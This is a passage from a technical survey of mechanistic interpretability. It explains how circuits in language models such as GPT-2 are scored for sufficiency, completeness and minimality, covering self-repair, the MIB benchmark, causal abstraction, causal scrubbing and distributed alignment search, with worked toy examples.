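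Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found the same thing with the indirect-object circuit. The 87% is a ratio of means, and the mean of the individual ratios was substantially higher. A few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. A small denominator is enough to produce such a score. If the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the score is 20,000%. These outliers are a good reason to prefer the ratio of means, but a report should still include the spread. Even the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

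They recommend reporting the worst cases along with the average. Later researchers have searched for such cases deliberately. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) cites work by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso that finds inputs on which published circuits diverge from the full model.

### One circuit, many scores

Miller and colleagues also varied the test while keeping the circuit fixed. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same combination of choices about what to ablate and how. For the indirect-object circuit, several of these choices changed the result:

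- *Nodes or edges.* Ablating a node changes a component's output for everything that reads it. Ablating an edge changes only what one component receives from another. Ablating edges gave substantially higher scores.
- *Mean or resample.* Values copied from single prompts with three unrelated names gave lower scores than averages over such prompts. The difference was statistically significant for nodes but not for edges.
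- *Token positions.* Scores were lower when the experimenters ignored the positions specified in the circuit and treated all positions alike.
- *The prompts.* Scores depended on which of the two names came first, and they rose as the experimenters averaged over more prompts to compute the mean.

Ablating edges raises the score even though it removes more of the network than ablating nodes does. Ablating nodes leaves every connection between the circuit's heads in place, including connections that the researchers never claimed were part of the circuit. Suppose a name-mover head receives a useful signal from one head in the circuit and a damping signal from another, and the circuit includes only the first connection. Ablating nodes keeps both signals, while ablating edges removes the damping signal and can push the score above 1. This could explain Miller and colleagues' result in GPT-2, though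 they don't establish that it does.

Some of these choices have a right answer. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges at particular positions, so a test of that claim should ablate edges and distinguish between positions. The median score on that test was well over 100%, a worse match than the 87%, which came from a test that didn't check the full claim.

No fixed correction could convert one kind of score into another, because taking token positions into account raised the scores for the indirect-object circuit but lowered them for a circuit that completes Python documentation in a small attention-only model. Miller and colleagues take the low scores to mean that this second circuit does important work at positions its discoverers had left out.

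The type of ablation can also change what the fully ablated model does. In a third case, Pythia 2.8B has to recall whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. With mean ablation of the whole model, it is right about a third of the time, as expected from guessing. With resampling it is never right, because the inserted values come from a prompt about a player of a different sport. The circuit was never right under resampling either. This doesn't refute the original finding, because its discoverers were looking for where the model recalls the fact and didn't claim to have found a full circuit. Subtracting *F*(all ablated) corrects for the different starting points, but the tests still differ because under resampling the circuit also has to overcome evidence for a wrong answer.

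Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. They show this with a tiny transformer that was compiled from a known program rather than trained. One of its connections carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. The correct circuit must include this connection under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but can omit it under resampling, which preserves that information. Three automatic search methods had seemed to miss part of this network's circuit because they used resampling, or an approximation to it, while the answer key assumed zero ablation. Miller and colleagues switched to the answer key for resampling and adapted the two methods that did not already test connections so that they did. All three methods then found the circuit perfectly.

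On this view, "how sufficient is the circuit?" has no answer until we say what the circuit has to do, for example whether it should include whatever makes GPT-2 expect a name at all. This explains well why zero ablation and mean ablation give different results, but not why the results differ between ablating nodes and ablating edges, or why they vary across prompts. Those differences reveal errors in the circuit itself.

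### Scoring a method at every circuit size

A fixed test lets researchers compare methods for finding circuits. The circuit track of *MIB* provides one for four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks are the indirect-object task, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. All entrants use the same pairs of original and altered prompts, and the evaluation ablates components by replacing their values with those from the altered prompt. Final scores come from test data that entrants can't see.

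Most search methods give every edge an importance score and keep those above a threshold, which determines the size of the circuit. Bigger circuits usually recover more of the behaviour, so comparing two methods at one threshold each could simply favour the one with the bigger circuit. Mueller and colleagues therefore build circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and plot the normalised sufficiency score against size as a curve. To compare circuits made of edges with circuits made of whole components, they count a component as all its outgoing edges.

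They summarise the curve in two ways, because researchers had been using the same word for two goals. The *integrated circuit performance ratio* (CPR) is the area under the curve. It measures how well the circuit performs the task, and higher is better, even if the circuit outperforms the model. The *integrated circuit-model distance* (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1. It measures how far the circuit's behaviour is from the model's, so 0 is best.

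Suppose two methods have these sufficiency scores at four equally spaced sizes, and we approximate each area by an average:

| | Scores at the four sizes | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Method B | 1.2, 1.8, 1.6, 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

B finds the components that help most with the task and leaves out those that reduce performance, while A comes closer to what the model does. Mueller and colleagues recommend CPR for finding what promotes a behaviour and CMD for explaining the whole algorithm, including when the model behaves badly.

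*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD can penalize a method for correctly identifying components with strong negative effects. Such a method will put those components in its circuits early, which lowers the sufficiency score and so raises CMD. This objection is fair if the goal is a ranked list of important components. It has less force if the goal is a small working copy of the model, because a circuit that contains the components that suppress a behavior but too few of those that produce it is a poor copy.

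Both areas also give most of their weight to large circuits. Circuits with more than half of the edges account for half of the area, while those with less than 1% account for a hundredth of it. A method whose circuits recover nothing at sizes up to 1% and everything from 2% upwards has a CMD of only about 0.015, so a very low CMD doesn't guarantee that the method can find a tiny circuit. A method that recovers nothing until it has more than half of the edges has a CMD of about 0.75. Random circuits in the benchmark score between 0.68 and 0.75.

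### Which methods do best

In the original comparison, EAP-IG-inputs, a version of attribution patching, did best on average by both measures. It averages the slope of the output over several points between the altered and original inputs, instead of using the slope at one point. Averaging helps when the output doesn't change in a straight line. The method's CMD was between 0.01 and 0.04 on the indirect-object task, depending on the model, but 0.22 for Llama on the harder science questions.

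Swapping each edge in turn to measure its effect exactly did not always give better results than estimating the effect. The exact method had a CMD of 0.02 on the indirect-object task with GPT-2 but 0.49 with Qwen 2.5. The method is so slow that Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples, which may be part of the reason it did not always do better. They also point out that the effects of ablating edges one at a time may not predict the effect of ablating thousands together, which is what a sufficiency test does.

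Methods also did better when they searched with the same kind of ablation that the benchmark uses for scoring. On the indirect-object task with GPT-2, plain attribution patching had a CMD of 0.03 when it used values from the altered prompt, compared with 0.29 with means and 0.30 with optimal constants. We would expect this from Miller and colleagues' results, and it is no reason to think that means or optimal constants are worse in general.

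Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report a competition on the same benchmark. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track. One team averaged the importance scores from several existing methods. Another resampled the training data, discarded edges whose effect changed sign from sample to sample, and chose the remaining edges more carefully. Here are some of the results, with the earlier leader for comparison:

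| | GPT-2, indirect object: CMD | CPR | Qwen 2.5, multiple choice: CMD | CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 1.85 | 0.08 | 1.16 |
| Averaging several methods | 0.03 | 2.43 | 0.04 | 1.19 |
| Discarding unstable edges | 0.02 | 1.89 | 0.08 | 1.04 |

Arad and colleagues think the best method depends on the measure. Averaging led on CPR, while discarding unstable edges was especially strong on CMD. But most of the CMD improvements were only about 0.01, and on multiple-choice questions with Llama, discarding unstable edges scored 0.45, much worse than the 0.14 for EAP-IG-inputs (lower is better). For many combinations of model and task, at least one team had no entry.

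The CMD and CPR in a row can't describe the same circuits. A set of circuits with an average sufficiency of 2.43 has an average distance from 1 of at least 1.43, yet the CMD in the same row is 0.03. Each method must therefore have selected different edges for the two measures, presumably ranking edges by the size of their effect for CMD and favouring positive effects for CPR. So a good method in this table is one whose importance scores can produce either kind of circuit.

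The gap between the two goals has since widened. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) introduces a method that learns importance scores by training, and reports first place on the benchmark's leaderboard with an average of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. If this is the average CPR, the circuits score far higher than the model itself. For a model with a logit difference of 4 and a fully ablated score of −4, a circuit with a sufficiency of 5.6 would have a logit difference of about 41.

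*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compares the released Matryoshka circuits with circuits from its own method across twelve combinations of model and task. The Matryoshka circuits had the higher CPR, but mostly because they overshot the model's preference for the right answer. Their CMD averages about 0.92, against 0.24 for the paper's own method. The Matryoshka average is worse than that of the random circuits in the original benchmark, although the comparison is loose because the random circuits consisted of edges and these consist of whole heads and MLPs. The Matryoshka circuits may still be useful for identifying which components promote the right answer, but they don't accurately reproduce how strongly the model prefers it.

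## Measuring completeness and minimality

A circuit can reproduce a behaviour perfectly but leave out a second mechanism in the model that does the same job, in which case removing the circuit would leave the model's behaviour almost unchanged. It can also include parts that do nothing. Sufficiency scores don't reveal either problem, so researchers test separately for what a circuit leaves out (completeness) and what it includes needlessly (minimality).

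### A network with a spare part and an idle one

Take an invented network with four parts, a, b, c and d. Each part has the value 1 when intact and 0 when ablated, and the network's score is

score = 2 × max(a, b) + c

The intact network scores 3. Either a or b is enough to earn 2 of those points, c adds the third, and d is idle. Here are four candidate circuits:

| Circuit | Score of the circuit alone | Score of the network without the circuit | Fault |
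|---|---|---|---|
| {a, c} | 3 | 2 | Omits b |
| {a, b, c} | 3 | 0 | None |
| {a, b, c, d} | 3 | 0 | Includes d |
| {a, b} | 2 | 1 | Omits c |

Three of these circuits have perfect sufficiency, but only {a, b, c} is correct. Ablating {a, c} in the full network shows that {a, c} is incomplete, because b takes over and the network keeps 2 of its 3 points. The same test can't show that d is idle in {a, b, c, d}.

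Ablating single parts is even less informative. Removing a, b or d changes nothing, and removing c lowers the score by 1 point. A researcher who ranked the parts this way would conclude that only c matters, although a and b together account for 2 of the 3 points.

Part a can produce 2 points by itself, yet the network doesn't need it. A part can also be necessary but not sufficient. Suppose another network has two parts, p and q, and scores 3 × p × q. Ablating p destroys the behaviour, but p alone scores 0. A part can even be necessary without computing any of the behaviour, as a power cable is when a computer plays chess.

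### The formal tests

*Interpretability in the Wild* defines both properties by removing further parts from the circuit. Let *F*(*C*) be the score of circuit *C* with everything outside it ablated, let *M* be the whole model, and let *C* ∖ *K* be the circuit without the set of parts *K*. A circuit is complete if

|*F*(*C* ∖ *K*) − *F*(*M* ∖ *K*)| is small for every subset *K* of *C*.

In other words, we damage the circuit and the model in the same way and check that their scores still match. If the model does better, something outside the circuit is helping it. For the circuit {a, c}, there are four possible sets to remove:

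| Parts removed (*K*) | Circuit without *K* | Network without *K* | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| c | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| a | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| a and c | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The circuit fails whenever we remove a. The circuit {a, b, c} passes for all eight of its subsets because it leaves out only the idle part. The whole network also passes, as any whole model must, so completeness alone does not require leaving any part out.

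When *K* is empty, the completeness test is the same as the sufficiency test, so a circuit that passes for every *K* is also sufficient. We have to report the empty case separately to get two scores, which can then differ in either direction. For example, in the p × q network, the circuit {p} fails the sufficiency test (0 against 3) but matches the model once we remove p (0 against 0).

For minimality, every part *v* of the circuit must matter in at least one situation. That is, for each *v* there must be some set *K* of other parts in the circuit for which

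|*F*(*C* ∖ (*K* ∪ {*v*})) − *F*(*C* ∖ *K*)| is large.

In {a, b, c}, part c passes with *K* empty, because removing it lowers the score from 3 to 2. Removing a from the intact circuit changes nothing. But if we remove b first, removing a lowers the score from 3 to 1, so a passes, and b passes in the same way. No choice of *K* makes d matter, so {a, b, c, d} isn't minimal.

The choice of *K* protects spare parts. A simpler rule would be to keep deleting parts as long as the score doesn't fall. That rule could delete d and then a, leaving the circuit {b, c}, which is sufficient but incomplete.

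### What the tests found in GPT-2 small

The indirect-object circuit has 26 attention heads, so it has about 67 million subsets. Testing each subset on 500 prompts, with one run of the circuit and one of the model per prompt, would take about 67 billion runs. Wang and colleagues instead chose *K* in three ways. They removed random sets of heads, whole groups such as all the name movers, and sets built up one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible.

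The gaps were small for the random sets and the whole groups, so the circuit at first seemed complete. The step-by-step search then found sets with gaps of up to 3.09 logits, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference. The circuit's sufficiency score is coincidentally also 87%. One set contains two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. Because the sets mix heads with different functions, they don't suggest what the circuit is missing, and the researchers left that question open.

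An average over a stated choice of interventions, of the kind Asiaee recommends, shows how large the gap usually is, whereas a search for the worst case does not. For {a, c}, the gap is 2 when *K* includes a and 0 otherwise, so the average gap is 0.2 if we remove each part with probability 0.1, and 1 if we remove each with probability 0.5. The average is useful for a claim about typical damage. But completeness is a claim about every subset, and a single subset with a large gap refutes it, so a low average would not weaken the 3.09 gap as evidence against the completeness of the indirect-object circuit.

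The easier tests were still useful because they showed that the full circuit improves on the smaller one, which lacks the backup and negative heads. The smaller circuit had done very well on sufficiency, but when the researchers removed random sets or whole groups of heads, the model kept much more of its performance than the circuit did. The step-by-step search, the hardest test, didn't show this improvement because the two circuits had similarly large gaps.

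Every head passed the minimality test, in that the researchers found a set *K* of other heads such that, with *K* already removed, removing the head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the original. Some heads passed easily, while others barely did. Removing the fourth S-inhibition head after the other three lowered the circuit's logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24, but for one backup head the largest reported drop was from 0.45 to 0.41.

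An effect of 0.04 logits is hard to interpret. A tester who can choose *K* freely will probably find some small effect for almost any head, and the paper doesn't compare these effects with those of randomly chosen heads. The score also ignores the direction of the change. When two of the three name movers were already gone, removing the third *raised* the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11. This counts as evidence that the head contributes, although it shows only that the head has an effect, not that it helps.

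### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads while checking for name movers they might have missed. They ablated all three known name movers at once, and to their surprise the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated path patching in the ablated model, found new heads affecting the answer directly, and added the eight strongest to the circuit. Four of these behave much like ordinary name movers. Two copy both names about equally, and the other two attend mainly to the subject, whose name is the wrong answer. After the ablation, the negative heads pushed against the right name less strongly, and one of them began to support it.

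Researchers call this *self-repair* because later parts of the network change what they do after an ablation and make up for some of the loss. Wang and colleagues suspected that it came from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that the network learns not to depend on any one of them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

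One experiment gave the model 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played, and compared each layer's direct effect on the top answer's logit with the total effect of ablating the layer. The total effect was smaller for most layers and prompts, although we would expect it to be at least as large, since ablating a layer also removes its contribution to the input of later layers.

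McGrath and colleagues then measured how each later layer's direct effect changed. In one case, ablating attention layer 18 increased the contribution of attention layer 20. Late MLP blocks, which normally push the top answer's logit down, pushed it down less after the ablation. For ablations of middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. If a layer contributes 4 logits directly and this compensation is the only other effect, ablating the layer lowers the output by only about 1.2 logits.

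A toy model in the paper shows that these two responses imply different things about what the ablated part was doing. Suppose a part outputs *x* = 3 and a later part adds *f* to it. In the erasure case, *f* is always −*x*, so the output is 0 whether or not we ablate *x*. In the self-repair case, *f* is 0 while *x* is intact and 3 when *x* is missing, so the output is 3 either way. Ablating *x* has zero total effect in both cases, even though *x* produced the whole output before the ablation in the self-repair case and never influenced it in the erasure case.

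The researchers had ablated whole layers, which is a drastic change. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads in several families of models, using ordinary text from the models' training data instead of prompts for one task. They measured self-repair as

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

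If a head contributes 0.5 directly to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair for many heads in later layers, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating a helpful head improved the prediction. A fixed correction, such as dividing every ablation effect by 0.3, therefore could not recover the true contributions.

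Some of this repair involves no backup component at all. Before computing the logits, the network rescales its final activation to a standard size. Removing a head usually makes the activation smaller, so the rescaling amplifies everything that remains. If *S* and *S*′ are the sizes before and after the ablation, then for a head with nothing after it except the rescaling,

change in logit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × original logit + (*S*/*S*′) × change in direct effect

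Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and the activation shrinks so that *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so the 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that such rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair. They also trace some of the repair in MLP blocks to small sets of neurons, but these vary from prompt to prompt, so it is doubtful that any short, fixed list of backups could be complete.

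Later layers also counteract earlier ones without any ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the activation and found that the two additions often point in partly opposite directions. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, so if the two additions are equally long, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. The pattern appeared in five of the seven model families they studied, including Llama 3 and Gemma. In one model whose checkpoints they examined, it was absent early in training and grew stronger later.

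Patrawala and colleagues distinguish this from self-repair because it occurs in normal runs, several times on nearly every token. But the two are probably related. Their interventions showed that each layer adjusts its correction to the strength of the previous layer's contribution. If we ablate a layer, the next one should then have less to cancel, so the total effect of the ablation will be smaller than the direct effect, as in the erasure case. They didn't find the pattern in GPT-2, the subject of much of the research on circuits, so completeness results from GPT-2 may not carry over to newer models.

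### Whether a silent backup belongs in the explanation

One might object that an account of an ordinary run could leave out a backup head and still be true, if the head does almost nothing until somebody ablates the name movers. McGrath and colleagues raise this problem but don't settle it. They ask whether responsibility for an output belongs to the layer that produced it or to the parts that would have compensated, and suggest that philosophical work on actual causation might help.

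Whether an explanation should include inactive heads seems to depend on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to know how GPT-2 produced "John" on a particular prompt can ignore a head that was inactive, but someone who wants to stop the model from doing the task has to know about it, because ablating the three name movers removes only 5% of the behaviour. The formal completeness test fits the second purpose, since it measures behaviour after ablation. So a low completeness score doesn't by itself refute an account of the intact model, unless the missing parts were also active before the ablation.

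Backups also make circuits harder to find, because a method that ranks components by the effect of ablating them will put a well-backed-up component near the bottom. McGrath and colleagues suggest that more important components are more likely to be backed up. If so, a small ablation effect is especially poor evidence that a component is unimportant.

### Comparing a circuit with chance

The tests in *Interpretability in the Wild* give no rule for how small a gap or how large an effect has to be. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced them with three statistical tests that need no search over subsets:

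- *Equivalence* tests whether the circuit preserves the behaviour. On a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to score higher than the model as to score lower. The test allowed anything between 40% and 60%.
- *Independence* tests whether the behaviour is located in the circuit. After ablating the circuit, the remaining network's scores should be statistically unrelated to the intact model's scores.
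- *Minimality* tests each connection in the circuit. The researchers added random paths to the circuit, removed a connection from each added path, and recorded how much the score changed. A real connection should matter more than 90% of these random ones.

Two small networks compiled from known programs passed all three tests. The tests were also applied to four circuits that researchers had found in trained models. These include the induction circuit, which continues repeated text, for example by completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". The greater-than circuit continues "from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year, and the docstring circuit completes Python documentation.

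| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction (two-layer model) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (four-layer model) | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| Indirect object (GPT-2 small) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (GPT-2 small) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The docstring entry is unclear because the paper's main text counts the circuit as minimal, but an appendix reports that fewer than half of its connections stood out from the random ones.

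None of the four circuits was equivalent to its model. The indirect-object circuit scored higher than GPT-2 on 24% of prompts, and the others on 10% or fewer. This test measures how often the circuit scores higher than the model, but not by how much. A circuit that always fell short by 0.001 logits would fail, while one that was 2 logits too high on half the prompts and 2 too low on the rest would pass. The test should therefore be used alongside a measure of error size.

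The induction circuit's pass on the independence test is also weaker evidence than it looks. A circuit passes if the test finds no relationship, which is more likely when there is little data, and the induction dataset had only 40 sequences. The measured dependence was 0.001 both for this circuit, which passed, and for the indirect-object circuit, which failed. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often the test misses a real relationship.

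They also found that they could remove about 20% of the connections in the indirect-object circuit, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit, with little effect on how well each matched the model. This suggests that many of the greater-than circuit's connections are unnecessary. The indirect-object result is harder to interpret, because this minimality test removes one connection from an otherwise intact circuit. The correct circuit {a, b, c} would fail such a test, since removing a changes nothing while b is there. The indirect-object circuit includes eight backup heads by design, so we should expect some of its connections to look useless. It could therefore fail this test even though it passed the other minimality test, which removes other heads first.

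Strict tests can make a decent circuit look worthless, so Shi and colleagues also compared the four circuits with random ones. The two GPT-2 circuits matched the model significantly better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. Ablating any of the four circuits did more damage than ablating random circuits of the same size from the rest of the model. The circuits are incomplete or include unnecessary parts, but they clearly capture part of how their models work.

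Oddly, for both GPT-2 circuits in this comparison, ablating the circuit moved the model further from its normal behaviour than ablating everything did. This happened when the researchers copied in values from altered prompts but not when they used zeros. The reason may be that the parts outside the circuit favour the wrong answer. Suppose the model's logit difference is normally 3.5. Ablating everything might give 0, while ablating only the circuit might leave parts that give −1, which is further from 3.5. The researchers conclude that the damage from ablating a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality.

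### Reading the three scores together

In this table, "complete" refers only to the tests where *K* isn't empty, so that it is separate from sufficiency:

| Sufficient | Complete | Minimal | Example | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | {a, b, c} | The circuit contains what matters and little else |
| Yes | Yes | No | {a, b, c, d} | Nothing is missing, but some parts are idle |
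| Yes | No | Yes | {a, c} | The circuit is one of several routes |
| Yes | No | No | {a, c, d} | The circuit is one of several routes and has idle parts |
| No | No | Yes | {a, b} | The circuit omits something that adds to the score |
| No | Yes | No | {p} in the p × q network | The circuit omits a partner that its parts need |

The last row shows why it's unwise to prune a circuit before it is sufficient. Removing p from the circuit {p} changes nothing, because the score is already 0 without q. A minimality test would therefore mark p as idle, although the model can't do the task without it.

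A circuit like {a, c} is evidence that these parts can produce the behaviour, but not that ablating them will stop it. Even if a circuit passes every test, the results cover only the prompts, the type of ablation and the sets *K* that the tester tried.

When a circuit is incomplete, the tester can use the removed set *K* to look for the missing parts. Once part a is ablated, removing part b lowers the network's score from 3 to 1, which makes b's effect visible for the first time. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads this way. The tester can add such parts to the circuit and repeat the completeness test before removing any idle parts.

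## Testing what an activation represents

The circuit tests show which components a behaviour depends on, but not what information those components pass on. Wang and colleagues needed separate experiments to learn that the early heads in the indirect-object circuit mostly signal a position, not a name. *Causal abstraction* makes such experiments systematic. The explanation is an algorithm with named intermediate values, and the claim is that particular activations in the network have the same causal role as those values.

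### An adder and its intermediate sum

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduces the method with a network that adds three digits, *x*, *y* and *z*. Suppose the network adds the first two, then adds the third to the result, and the activation at some location L holds the intermediate sum *S* = *x* + *y*.

To test this, we run the network on a *source* input, (4, 5, 6), and save the activation at L. We then run it on a *base* input, (1, 2, 3), but replace the activation at L with the saved one. In the algorithm, the same swap sets *S* to 9 and leaves *z* at 3, so the answer changes from 6 to 12. If the network also outputs 12, the swap counts as a match.

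One match would prove little here. Each source digit is 3 higher than the matching base digit, so the answer would be 12 whichever two digits L held the sum of. The source input (5, 9, 4) is more informative:

| What L holds | Answer with source (4, 5, 6) | Answer with source (5, 9, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| *x* + *y* | 12 | 17 |
| *x* + *z* | 12 | 11 |
| *y* + *z* | 12 | 14 |
| *x* + *y* + *z* | 15 | 18 |
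| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) applies this reasoning to a GPT-2 small model trained to add three numbers. It tests at each layer whether the model has combined none of the numbers, a particular pair, or all three.

*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. A location that the network ignores still scores above zero, because swapping it leaves the base answer in place, and that answer is correct whenever the two inputs have the same *S*. This happens 6.7% of the time for random digits and can easily happen half the time for a yes-or-no task, so an IIA of 0.5 may not be evidence that the location represents *S*.

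The general theory, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out, is stricter. Let τ be the translation from the network's activations to the algorithm's values. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every input and every intervention,

τ(network's state after the intervention) = algorithm's state after the translated intervention.

A causal abstraction has to match the network's intermediate values as well as its output, whereas IIA compares only outputs. Even an IIA of 100% therefore doesn't establish a causal abstraction, as Erik Jenner and his co-authors point out on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. If a network always outputs 7, any algorithm that always outputs 7 gets a perfect score, whatever its intermediate steps.

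The adder has a less obvious version of this problem, because L might hold *x* and *y* separately, with a later layer adding them. Swapping L would then transfer both digits and produce 12, just as it would if L held their sum. To tell the difference, a tester can look for a part of L that holds *x* alone. If swapping that part from (5, 9, 4) into (1, 2, 3) gives 5 + 2 + 3 = 10, and this works on other pairs too, the digits are still separate at L.

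### Causal scrubbing

In 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a related test called *causal scrubbing*. It changes things that, according to the hypothesis, shouldn't matter and checks that the answer stays the same, whereas the adder test changes a value that should matter and checks for the predicted new answer.

For the base input (1, 2, 3), the hypothesis implies that L matters only because *x* + *y* is 3, so we can replace the activation at L with the one from (3, 0, 8), and the answer should still be 6. The location that holds *z* can take its activation from (7, 7, 3). Anything the hypothesis leaves out takes its activation from a random input, as in resample ablation. If L held only *x*, the answer would change to 3 + 2 + 3 = 8, and the hypothesis would fail.

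Scrubbing uses the algorithm only to determine which replacements are allowed. It doesn't use the algorithm's answer, so an algorithm that adds the first two digits and then subtracts the third would pass, although the IIA test would reject it.

Scrubbing is also stricter because it can send values from different inputs down different routes. Suppose L holds *x* as well as the sum, and one route from L adds *x* to the answer while another subtracts it. Swapping L changes both routes together, so *x* cancels and the test passes. Scrubbing can take the first route's value from (3, 0, 8) and the second's from (0, 3, 5). Both inputs have *S* = 3, but the answer is now 6 + 3 − 0 = 9, so the hypothesis fails. Erik Jenner and his co-authors expect each method to accept some hypotheses that the other rejects. They also note that scrubbing averages the outputs over all inputs before comparing them,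 so errors in opposite directions can cancel, as they can in sufficiency scores.

### Learning which direction to swap

Both tests assume that we know where to look. Early work tried out sets of neurons, but a value is often spread over neurons that also carry other values. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the problem in a tiny network that computes "*p* and *q*", where each input is 1 for true and 0 for false. Its two hidden neurons are

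*h*₁ = 0.94*p* − 0.34*q*
*h*₂ = 0.34*p* + 0.94*q*

and it answers "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is more than 1.8, which gives the right answer for every input.

Suppose we guess that *h*₁ holds *p*. In a first run, with *p* = 0 and *q* = 1, the neurons' values are (−0.34, 0.94). In a second run, with both inputs true, they are (0.60, 1.28). Copying *h*₁ from the second run into the first should make *p* true and so produce "true", but the total is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54 and the network answers "false". The test fails because we were wrong about where the network holds *p*, even though we had the right algorithm. The direction (0.94, 0.34) holds *p*, because 0.94*h*₁ + 0.34*h*₂ equals *p* on every input. Copying the value along that direction from the second run into the first gives (0.60, 1.28), a total of 1.88, and the answer "true".

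*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) finds such directions by training:

1. Choose an algorithm, a layer, and the number of directions to use for each intermediate value.
2. Make many pairs of base and source inputs, and let the algorithm compute the right answer after each swap.
3. Start from random directions at right angles to one another. Adjust them by gradient descent until swapping along them makes the network give those answers. The network's own weights stay fixed.
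4. Measure IIA, preferably on new pairs.

*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended the method to learn the number of directions too and applied it to Alpaca, a chat model based on LLaMA.

Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a small network that decides whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. The natural algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. DAS reached an IIA of 100% for it in the first layer, while the best groups of neurons that a search could find reached 60%. A rival algorithm that simply carries the first object forward stayed near 50%, which is chance for this task. (The scores are the best of three runs and come from the training pairs, so they are somewhat flattering.)

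They also ran the check that was needed for the adder, testing whether directions that seem to hold a relation hold only the inputs to it. In a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, DAS found directions that seemed to hold whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal", again with an IIA of 100%. A second search within those directions found a part that held the identity of the first word, with an IIA of 97 to 98%. So BERT had stored the two words but had not yet computed the relation between them. The same search in the small network did no better than chance, which suggests that the network had computed whether two inputs matched.

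### Benchmarks for locating variables

RAVEL (Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a method can separate different facts about the same thing, as in the earlier example of changing Paris's country to Japan while leaving its language French. Copying the whole activation works poorly because it changes the language along with the country. In the original comparison on Llama 2 7B, a version of DAS trained on several attributes at once did best.

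The second track of the *MIB* benchmark tests methods for locating variables. Most of its tasks score a method by how often a swap produces the predicted answer. DAS again did best, and SAE features did no better than plain neurons. In the benchmark's 2025 competition, one team improved on DAS, partly by replacing straight directions with non-linear maps.

DAS is trained to do almost exactly what these benchmarks measure, so its lead isn't surprising. LIME has a similar advantage on erasure tests. The objections to DAS mostly concern what such training can find.

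### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023) argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that a direction can pass the test without carrying the variable. Their toy network turns an input *x* into the activation (*x*, 0, *x*) and outputs twice the second number plus the third. The output equals *x* and comes entirely from the third number. The first number varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0.

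We can now swap along the diagonal between the first and second numbers, with base *x* = 1 and source *x* = 5. The two activations differ by (4, 0, 4). The part of that difference along the diagonal is (2, 2, 0), so the base activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for the source input, so the swap looks perfect. But the third number, which actually carries *x*, is still 1. The output changed because of the second number, which never varies in normal use. Makelov and colleagues call such a route dormant.

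They found a similar case in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. Swapping one learned direction in an MLP's output lowered the logit difference by 46.7%, but swapping the MLP's entire output raised it by 8%. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) reproduces these figures. If the direction's effect came from information that the MLP normally passes on, we would expect the full swap to lower the difference too, unless something else in the MLP's output worked against it.

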